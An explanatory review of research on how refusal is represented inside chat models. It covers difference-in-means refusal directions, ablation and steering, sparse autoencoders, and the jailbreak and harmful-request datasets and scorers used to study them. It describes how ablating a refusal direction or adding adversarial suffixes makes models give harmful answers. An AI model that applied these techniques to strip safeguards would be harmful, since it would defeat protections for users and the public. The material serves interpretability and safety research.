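# Finding refusal and harmful-intent features in language models with harmful-request and jailbreak datasets

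## Refusal, activations and the prompt datasets

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware, fraud schemes or harassment, and the models usually do so with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". To find what inside a model produces these refusals, researchers usually run it on harmful and harmless requests, record the numbers it computes for each, and look for differences between the two groups. A difference may reflect only that the request is harmful, or it may be part of what makes the model refuse, and much of the research tries to tell which. Most of the harmful requests come from a few public collections, so the results depend on what those collections contain. They also depend on how researchers score the models' answers.

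### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model first trained on huge amounts of web text just continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on conversations, and this stage includes safety training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and grouped them by two kinds of safety training. The Qwen and Yi models were trained on example answers (fine-tuning), and the Gemma and Llama models on judgements about which answers are better (preference optimisation).

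*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the common training algorithms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns people's preferences and rewards the chat model for satisfying them. Direct preference optimisation does without the second model, and in another variant an AI system supplies the feedback. Developers combine these algorithms with collections of unsafe prompts and with red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers before release. This often produces what Mazeika and colleagues call a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and refuses to carry it out. The training doesn't guarantee that a model performs these two steps separately.

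Safety training has changed somewhat for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) describe two cases in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* The developers of DeepSeek-R1 used a safety reward model that they had trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. GPT-OSS-20B went through "deliberative alignment", in which it first learned to recall and reason over written safety rules in its chain of thought, and then received rewards from a judge model that had access to the rules.

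A chat model without a chain of thought begins its answer with the first words it produces. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, the decision whether to refuse must therefore happen at the boundary between the user's request and the model's reply. This is why so many studies examine that boundary.

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that are too incomplete to answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person with a body. It also includes over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

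### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. The MLP, a small neural network, then works on each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. If xᵢ is the vector of token i at the start of a layer, Arditi and colleagues write the update as:

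x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The value of this vector at one layer is an activation. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can also add or subtract a vector partway through the computation and see how the answer changes.

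Chat models receive the user's request inside a template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The fixed tokens between the request and the answer are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request to a given model, but attention carries information about the request into their activations. Researchers can therefore compare requests of any length and wording at the same tokens. Arditi and colleagues look for their refusal direction only at these tokens, and Joad and colleagues read the activation of the token immediately before the answer in most of their experiments.

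### Directions and linear probes

A widely held hypothesis says that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. On this view, the more a concept is present in the text, the further the activation lies along a particular vector. The simplest way to look for such a vector is the difference in means, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless prompts:

r = mean of x over harmful prompts − mean of x over harmless prompts

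Arditi and colleagues compute the difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, once for every combination of layer and post-instruction token, which gives them many candidate vectors. Each vector points from the harmless average towards the harmful one, and its length is the distance between the two. A refusal direction is a vector in activation space that lowers refusal when removed and raises it when added, so a difference in means should be called a refusal direction only after an experiment has shown both effects.

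Ablation removes a direction from the activations while the model runs. The experimenter replaces each activation x with x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is the vector r scaled to length one and r̂·x measures how far x lies along that direction. For example, suppose an invented activation has only two coordinates, x = (3, 4.2), and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.16, and subtracting 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves (−0.096, 0.072), which has no component along r̂. In steering, the experimenter instead adds a multiple of r to the activations.

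A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as "harmful". It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The probe is dense when it uses every coordinate. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions fit the labels, so the probe can rely on any consistent difference between the two groups of prompts, including length or phrasing. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to recover the label. Ablation and steering are used to test the causal question of whether the model uses that information.

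### Sparse autoencoders

A difference in means yields one vector and gives no account of what the vector consists of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into smaller parts. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In its simplest form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss with two terms:

encoder: a = ReLU(Wx + b)

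decoder: x̂ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + c

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The encoder gives each of the m units a strength aⱼ, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each unit's direction vⱼ by its strength, then adds up the results and a constant c. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, with λ setting their relative weight. A unit together with its direction is a sparse feature, which many papers call a latent.

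Suppose the activation is again (3, 4.2), the dictionary holds three directions, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the encoder weights are the same three vectors, and c is zero. Multiplying the activation by the weights gives 3, 4.2 and 5.16. If the encoder's constants are −4, −4.5 and −0.16, the sums are −1, −0.3 and 5, so after ReLU only the third unit is active, with strength 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is 0.2 too low in the second coordinate. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54. The first two units could rebuild the activation exactly, at strengths 3 and 4.2, but the activity penalty would be 0.72. Training therefore favours the third unit alone, despite the small error.

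*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) writes an activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, so a study that examines only sparse features misses anything in the error term. The paper uses two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, whose dictionaries have 32 and 8 times as many units, respectively, as the activations have coordinates. Both enforce sparsity a little differently from the simple penalty. Units in Gemma Scope stay at zero until they pass a learned threshold, while Llama Scope keeps only the strongest few units for each activation.

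Sparse features come without names, so another language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description. Yeo and colleagues distrust these descriptions as evidence, because a plausible description may not match what the feature does in the computation. They test features by intervention first and read the descriptions afterwards.

### Where the prompts come from

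Seven prompt datasets recur in this research. A harmful-request dataset contains plainly worded harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request that someone has reworded or wrapped in other text to make a model less likely to refuse it.

| Dataset | Size | Made for |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful instructions in the released file | testing attacks on safety training |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with images | comparing attacks and defences |
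| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts | reproducible jailbreak tests |
| WildJailbreak | about 262,000 prompts with answers | safety training |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones | measuring over-refusal |
| OR-Bench | about 80,000 prompts that only seem harmful | measuring over-refusal at scale |
| Alpaca | about 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers | teaching models to follow instructions |

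Many of the other datasets derive from AdvBench. To build it, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed an uncensored chat model five examples and had it generate ten more. The paper reports a total of 500 instructions, slightly fewer than are in the file that later studies use. AdvBench also includes a set of harmful statements, which matters little for research on refusal. They wanted instructions that safety-trained models refuse when asked directly. When asked 388 of them this way, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and Claude 2 with none.

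Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench more carefully. They used GPT-4 to summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote requests by hand using the summary as a guide, and removed those that many people might make for good reasons. Of the 400 text-only requests, 200 are short and self-contained like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 refer to an accompanying passage. One team member tried to answer 20 random requests from each of several datasets using Google, and succeeded with half of the AdvBench sample but none of the HarmBench requests with a passage. Research on refusal directions still tends to use the short requests. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, evaluate on 159 of them.

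*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a business model for a fake charity with a request for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues took 18 of the harmful requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and wrote the other 55. The harmless requests are meant to identify models that react to alarming words. Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama-2 more than 60%, although Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some are borderline. Because the datasets overlap, a researcher who fits a direction on AdvBench and tests it on JailbreakBench may use the same request for both. Arditi and colleagues filtered their data to prevent this.

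XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that seem harmful. XSTest has questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), where only the verb sounds dangerous, and contrasts them with unsafe prompts. OR-Bench has similar prompts that language models generated in bulk. Yamaguchi and colleagues combined OR-Bench with four harmful-request datasets to get a pool of 1,946 prompts on which models sometimes refuse and sometimes comply.

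WildJailbreak is the main source of disguised harmful requests. It contains both plain and disguised prompts, and each kind includes harmful and harmless requests. The disguises imitate tactics from real users' chats. In the samples Yeo and colleagues print, a typical prompt uses polite, hypothetical language and replaces words that would reveal its purpose. Such prompts suit an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

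Alpaca comes from a Stanford project on teaching models to follow instructions. It wasn't made for safety research, but refusal researchers use it because almost all of its instructions are harmless. However, Alpaca instructions differ from AdvBench instructions in more than harmfulness, and the harmful-request datasets contain duplicates and cues that give away harmful intent.

### Harmful, refused, jailbroken

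Studies label their data for harmful intent, refusal and jailbreak success, and often treat the three labels as one. Harmful intent is a property of the request, which asks for help in causing harm whether or not the model refuses. Refusal is a property of the answer. Jailbreak success depends on both the request and the answer, because the answer must supply the harmful help requested.

Suppose somebody asks a chat model for a fake doctor's note to get a day off work. The model declines; the request is (mildly) harmful and the model has refused. The person asks again and says that the note is a prop for a play. If the model now writes a usable note, the request is still harmful, there is no refusal, and the jailbreak has worked. But the model might instead respond with a friendly paragraph on honesty in the workplace. That answer contains no refusal in the ordinary sense, and the jailbreak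 has failed. Finally, a new employee asks what a genuine doctor's note looks like, and the model declines that too. Here is a refusal with no harmful intent anywhere. (Some people who mention a play really are staging one, so even the first label can require a judgement call.)

The most common comparison is between AdvBench and Alpaca. Chat models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and almost nothing in Alpaca, so the labels for harm and refusal nearly always match, and a vector that separates the two sets might track harm, refusal or some mixture. Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four pools: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. Their test set has 50 prompts from each. To choose sparse features, though, they compare only harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They do this to exclude cases where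 the model behaved abnormally, but it means that both labels change at once. Separating harm from refusal requires the other two pools, which are harder to fill because they consist of a model's mistakes.

A "refusal direction" can be computed from prompts grouped in different ways. Arditi and colleagues group prompts by whether the request is harmful, then average the activations over each group. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead group them by whether a model consistently refused or consistently answered. The two methods would give nearly the same groups on AdvBench and Alpaca, but not on a pool with many borderline prompts.

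### Scoring the answers

Researchers rely on automatic scorers when they have hundreds or thousands of answers to label. The oldest method is phrase matching, in which a program searches each answer for expressions such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and records a refusal if it finds one. This catches memorised stock refusals, but it doesn't check whether the rest of the answer is coherent or harmful. Those checks matter most in experiments on a model's internals, because an intervention that reduces the model's output to gibberish also removes the apologies, and phrase matching then counts the gibberish as a non-refusal.

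Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label an answer safe or unsafe, given the conversation and a list of forbidden categories. Arditi and colleagues use Llama Guard 2 alongside phrase matching, so each answer gets one score for refusal and another for safety.

The HarmBench classifier has a narrower task: it judges whether the answer does what the harmful request asked for. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on labels from GPT-4, in 15 rounds. Under their criteria, a clear attempt counts even if its code has errors or it comes with warnings. Merely discussing the request does not count, nor does harmful text on another subject. These criteria are meant to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill.

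Mazeika and colleagues compared the scorers with human judgement on about 600 answers. Chao and colleagues did the same on 200 jailbreak prompts with answers, which three experts labelled, and 100 harmless examples from XSTest.

| Scorer | Agreement with people, Mazeika and colleagues | Agreement with people, Chao and colleagues | Successful jailbreaks missed, Chao and colleagues | False alarms, Chao and colleagues |
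|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 69.9% | 56.0% | 9.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | 72.0% | 60.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | – | 87.7% | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2% | 78.3% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 88.4% | 90.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-70B as judge | – | 90.7% | 5.5% | 11.6% |

Phrase matching produces false positives because it counts any answer without an apology as a successful jailbreak. The first Llama Guard made the opposite error, missing three in five successful jailbreaks. Its successor did far better, so a result attributed only to "Llama Guard" is hard to interpret without the version number.

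The HarmBench classifier's accuracy is 15 points lower in the second test. Its developers ran the first test and labelled the answers by the same criteria they had used to build the classifier. In the second test, Chao and colleagues trace many of the false positives to the harmless XSTest examples. There may therefore be fewer false positives in a study that scores only answers to harmful requests, but 93% accuracy still isn't a safe assumption.

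Mazeika and colleagues also tested the scorers on deliberately odd answers. When a model first refused and then complied, phrase matching was right 45.2% of the time, Llama Guard 50.8% and the HarmBench classifier 95.7%. On random harmless paragraphs, phrase matching fell to 28.2%, while Llama Guard reached 99.0%.

Those paragraphs were at least coherent, but the evidence on how Llama Guard handles incoherent answers is contradictory. Yeo and colleagues, who used its third version, write in their main text that it often gives low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant answers. In their appendix, they write that it often flags nonsense as unsafe, and they give an example in which both Llama Guard and phrase matching classified an answer that repeated the word "the" over and over as a successful jailbreak. The first error would make a broken model look safe, while the second would make it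 look as though the intervention had removed refusal. Yeo and colleagues switched to the HarmBench classifier, which did not count their printed examples as successful jailbreaks.

Some studies have moved from a yes-or-no label to a scale. Yamaguchi and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is.

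The number of tokens a model may generate also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that it can change success rates under phrase matching by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512. Arditi and colleagues also stop at 512, but Yeo and colleagues stop at 256 and Chao and colleagues, by default, at 150. A study with a shorter limit can therefore miss a late refusal that another study would include.

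## Adding and removing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of the 13 chat models they tested. Later studies show that such directions affect refusal far more than random directions do. They also show that many different directions can change refusal, and that some kinds of refusal persist after researchers remove a direction derived from harmful requests.

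### From prompts to candidate vectors

The 128 harmful training prompts were a random sample from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023. MaliciousInstruct is another collection of plainly worded harmful instructions, and TDC2023 comes from the competition that preceded HarmBench. Arditi and colleagues used 32 short requests from HarmBench for validation, which here means choosing between candidate vectors. The harmless prompts were Alpaca instructions, 128 for training and 32 for validation. For example, the harmful training prompts include a request for phishing scam ideas, and the harmless prompts include a request for two benefits of going to college.

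Each combination of layer and post-instruction token gives one difference in means. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it yields 160 candidate vectors.

### Choosing one vector by its effects

Generating full answers for every candidate would take too long, so Arditi and colleagues estimated refusal from the first token of the answer. Each model family starts its refusals in one or two stock ways. Gemma's begin with "I", as in "I cannot". If P is the total probability of these opening tokens, the score is its log-odds:

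refusal score = ln(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0 means a refusal is as likely as not, and a score of 2.2 means a 90% probability of refusal. The researchers also used the score to discard harmful validation prompts that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. As a result, the labels for harm and refusal matched on every validation prompt.

For each candidate, they measured the average refusal score after ablating it on the harmful validation prompts and after adding it on the harmless prompts. They also ablated it on the harmless prompts and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They kept a candidate only if adding it brought the average score on harmless prompts above zero and ablating it hardly changed those probabilities. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose ablation lowered the score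 on harmful prompts the most.

They also excluded candidates from the last layers. A vector there may correspond to a particular word, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and removing it would stop the model from writing the refusal phrase without affecting whatever led the model to refuse.

Ablating the chosen vector lowered the average refusal score on harmful prompts to between −4.2 and −14.4 in every model, a refusal probability of 1.4% or less. The results of adding the vector varied much more. On harmless prompts, the average score reached 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, a refusal probability above 99.9%, but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, or about 53%. Both vectors passed because the rule required only a score above zero.

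### The two interventions

To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues add the whole vector to the activations of every token, at the layer that the vector came from:

x′ = x + r

Removing refusal involves ablating the direction at every layer and every token, replacing each residual stream activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is the unit vector along the refusal direction. Otherwise, a later layer could add the same component back. Ablation is therefore a much broader intervention than addition.

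Suppose activations have two coordinates, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (0, 1). The difference r is (3, 0), and scaling it to length one gives r̂ = (1, 0). A harmful prompt with activation x = (2.5, 0.8) has r̂·x = 2.5, so ablation subtracts 2.5r̂ to give (0, 0.8), leaving the second coordinate unchanged. Adding r to a harmless activation of (0.2, 1.1) gives (3.2, 1.1), which is close to the harmful average.

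In this example ablation moves the prompt to the harmless side, but it doesn't always. If the harmful and harmless averages were (5, 1) and (2, 1), r would be the same, and ablation would still set the first coordinate to 0, which is as far below the harmless average as 4 is above it. Addition moves every activation by the same distance, whereas ablation erases all differences along the direction, including those between harmless prompts.

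### Results on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested removing the refusal direction on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and adding it on 100 new, harmless Alpaca instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction made the models refuse fewer harmful requests and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

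In one example, with r added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga and explained that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector changed the model's stated reason as well as its opening words, which would be hard to explain if r represented only the phrase "I cannot".

Some answers after ablation show why two scores were necessary. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it wrote something closer to a recipe for a bath bomb, which contained no refusal phrase but wasn't harmful either. Qwen 72B once began with a stock refusal and then gave a harmful outline.

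An intervention could also lower refusal by damaging the model in general. To check, the researchers ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with a mathematically equivalent form of ablation. Scores fell by less than 1% on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a mathematics test. TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories, was the exception, with scores falling by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Its questions are close to topics that models refuse, so ablation might change the answers to them. The side effects on the other tests were small partly because the researchers had already rejected candidate directions that changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

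### Necessary and sufficient?

Arditi and colleagues write that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The evidence for "necessary" is that refusal rates on JailbreakBench fell when ablation removed the component along r, so much of the models' refusal on those prompts depends on that component. A stronger reading, that a model can't refuse without the component, conflicts with another result in the same paper. The researchers ran ablation on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), and used the HarmBench classifier to count harmful answers. The rates for the models without any intervention come from tests with the system prompt.

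| Model | Harmful answers, no intervention | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Even with the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful help in only 4.4% of cases when it had its system prompt, so something else was preventing harmful answers. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules that Qwen's lacks, but these don't fully explain the result, because the two Qwen models that received Llama-2's prompt still gave harmful answers 75.5% and 78.0% of the time. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 responds more strongly to system prompts in general. They also computed r from prompts without a system prompt, so r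 may miss a component that matters only when there is one.

The claim that r is sufficient for refusal rests on the addition experiment, which shows that adding r is enough to make a model refuse harmless instructions. It doesn't show that ordinary refusals start this way, that r is the only vector that could have this effect, or what r represents. A vector that made every request seem dangerous would pass the test, and so would one that triggered refusal directly. The answer about yoga fits the first possibility better. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and acknowledge that the vector could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that people would recognise. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities because harm and refusal change together between the two groups of prompts, but later experiments try to separate them.

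The choice of vector further limits the conclusions. The researchers picked the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal, then avoided circularity by testing it on new prompts, so the effect is real. But the result concerns the best of many candidates, and it doesn't show that the difference between harmful and harmless activations controls refusal wherever one measures it. They describe the paper as an "existence proof", which is about right, since it shows that each of these models contains a vector that increases refusal when added and reduces it when removed.

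Both interventions produce activations that might never occur when a person types a request, so Arditi and colleagues also examined what happens to the direction when text alone stops a model from refusing. An adversarial suffix is text, usually meaningless to people, that a computer search has found to make a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B in three versions: unchanged, with one adversarial suffix found for that model, and with a random suffix of the same length.

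They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and r, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was high for the plain requests, with or without a random suffix, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless prompts. The attention heads (the parallel units inside attention) that contribute most to r had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. So the direction also weakens when text in the prompt causes refusal to fail, at least for one suffix in one small model.

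### Comparing with random directions

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change its answers. To show that a particular direction matters, researchers need to compare its effect with that of an arbitrary vector of the same length. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ran this control in *Which Words a Model Fears* on eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters.

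Their direction comes from contrasting single words instead of whole requests. They appended a harm word such as "bomb" to a prompt and a neutral word such as "garden" to the same prompt, then subtracted the second activation from the first. Averaging these differences over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs gave one direction per model. Because the two versions of a prompt differ by only one word, this method removes many of the differences between AdvBench and Alpaca that are unrelated to harm. However, the controls therefore apply to a direction related to the one from Arditi and colleagues, not to that direction itself.

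Zhang and colleagues tested the direction on 136 combinations of prompts and words that they hadn't used to compute it. For prompts with a harm word, subtracting 1.5 times the average shift lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. For the original prompts, adding the same amount raised the rate by 4 to 39 points. Half that amount always had the same kind of effect, but a smaller one. Random directions of equal length, perpendicular to the model's own, changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

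A random vector of equal length is still a fairly weak control, because a model may be insensitive to most directions, in which case the vector's failure to change refusal is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues therefore also enlarged a random vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on benign prompts as much as the real direction did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the original length. The real direction still reduced refusal more in every model. In Qwen3.5-4B it reduced refusal by 0.27, while the enlarged random vector had no net effect. In the 27-billion-parameter version it reduced refusal by 0.25, only 0.11 more than the random vector, which therefore had more than half the effect of the real direction. They tested only one enlarged vector per model, so the individual margins are rather uncertain.

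On Qwen3.5-4B they also tried an even closer imitation of the real direction, made by permuting the signs of its coordinates. In a test where the real direction changed refusal by 0.083, the imitation changed it by 0.028 and a random direction by −0.005. They also labelled whether the answers gave real help. Real help changed by nearly the same amount as refusal, in the opposite direction, so the intervention affected more than whether the answers contained an apology.

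A direction can outperform all these controls and still account for only part of refusal. Zhang and colleagues subtracted increasing amounts of the direction from Qwen3.5-4B. At the largest amount, refusal of OR-Bench's difficult harmless prompts fell by 0.215, while refusal of its toxic prompts, which started at 0.986, fell by only 0.041. The direction evidently matters most for prompts that the model might either refuse or answer.

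### Cones of directions

The method of Arditi and colleagues always returns one vector per model, so it can't show whether there are others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more by training directions instead of computing them from averages. They start with a random vector and repeatedly adjust it to reduce a loss with three terms. The loss is low if ablating the vector makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

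They tried this on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the trained vectors changed refusal about as much as ablating the difference in means, but lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average. The difference in means was also less dependable than the original results might suggest, because in many models, particularly those in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidate vectors had side effects that were too large.

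Wollschläger and colleagues then trained several vectors together, b₁ to b_N, all perpendicular to one another and of length one. They wanted every mixture of these vectors with positive weights to control refusal too. Such a set of mixtures is a cone:

{λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero}

For example, if b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which would require a negative weight on b₂. Negative weights are excluded because they could cancel part of the effect.

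To test a cone, they drew 256 vectors from it and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but as the number of dimensions grows, more of the vectors have only a weak effect. In Gemma 2 2B, performance drops sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version, against 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves room for more distinct directions.

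A cone doesn't by itself prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose that only r̂ = (1, 0) matters, and take the perpendicular vectors b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (0.71, −0.71). Both overlap with r̂, and so does every direction between them. Ablating b₁ from the activation (3, 0) leaves about (1.5, −1.5), which halves the component along r̂. If that is enough to make the model answer, a two-dimensional cone can appear even though only one direction matters. This explanation is less convincing in higher dimensions, because if five perpendicular vectors overlap equally with r̂, ablating one of them removes only a fifth of the component.

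### Independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also tried to rule out overlap directly by training a vector to be perpendicular to the difference in means. When they ablated either vector, the other still weakened in later layers. Ablating a vector doesn't immediately affect a perpendicular one, but the following layers compute new activations from the altered ones and can mix the two.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions r and s are independent in this sense if, at every layer under consideration, ablating one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged:

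cos(x, r) = cos(x after ablating s, r)

cos(x, s) = cos(x after ablating r, s)

"x after ablating s" is the activation the model computes when s is also removed from all earlier layers, so it includes indirect effects. Training adds a penalty for any change in these similarities at the last token. The condition therefore holds only approximately, and the penalty does not cover other tokens.

With this penalty they found a refusal direction independent of the difference in means, then another independent of both, and so on. Ablating each one produced more harmful answers than ablating random vectors did, although the later directions had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together worked better with each direction added, and with four or more it worked better than ablating the difference in means. But ablating several differences in means from different layers brought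 no improvement. If the independent directions were only different views of one component, removing more of them shouldn't have helped so much.

Training can in principle produce a vector that disrupts refusal but plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. To check for this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes that would suppress the first of their independent directions. The suffixes did suppress it, and the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when the researchers ablated the direction. So input text can suppress this direction, but that is weaker evidence than finding that the direction drives ordinary refusals. The researchers also made the target answers for training by adding or ablating the difference in means, so all their directions learned to reproduce the same behaviour and may be more similar as a result. They mention this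 as a limitation and think that more varied targets might uncover further mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Everything so far concerns refusals of harmful or harmful-looking requests, but Joad and colleagues also studied other kinds. They computed separate directions for 11 groups of prompts from XSTest, WildGuardMix, SORRY-Bench and CoCoNot. Each direction is a difference in means, computed from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Seven groups involve safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice and XSTest's over-refusal prompts. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as a person.

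Joad and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of directions in Gemma 2 9B. They call values of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs are in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are almost the same, at 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests are nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. Small samples don't explain the differences, because when the researchers recomputed a direction from other prompts of the same kind, the similarity averaged at least 0.95.

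A similarity of 0.5 is harder to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions take their harmless prompts from the same pool, which by itself makes them more similar than two random vectors with thousands of coordinates, whose similarity would be near zero. If the average activations for crimes, incomplete requests and harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the harmless corner would then meet at 60 degrees, which is a similarity of exactly 0.5. The values near 0.5 are therefore compatible with a shared refusal component but don't demonstrate one.

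Steering gives better evidence. Joad and colleagues added each direction while three models answered the 200 test prompts, which were drawn equally from the four pools described earlier. Without steering, the refusal rate was therefore 50% on both the harmful and the harmless half. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% on the harmful half and 93% on the harmless half. Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B mostly behaved the same way, but adding the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen left refusal at 50% on the harmful half and 47% on the harmless half.

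The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since almost everything gets refused at these strengths, which leaves little room for the rates to differ. In a separate series of tests on Gemma with weaker steering, all the directions increased over-refusal, but at one intermediate strength the rate ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction.

The directions differ most in how they make the models refuse. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it couldn't understand the question if it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests. If it was steered along the direction for humanizing requests, it said it was an AI and had no feelings. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify such answers. In Gemma, the humanizing direction produced refusals about the model's abilities in all 25 cases, and the general safety direction always produced refusals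 about harm. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where even the humanizing direction most often led to refusals about safety.

### When ablation fails to transfer

If all 11 directions were interchangeable, ablating one would remove every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues tested this by ablating a direction derived from safety prompts. They used 47 prompts for each kind of refusal, all of which Gemma had originally refused. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused after ablation for some of these kinds.

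| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Has no determinate answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Exceeds the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
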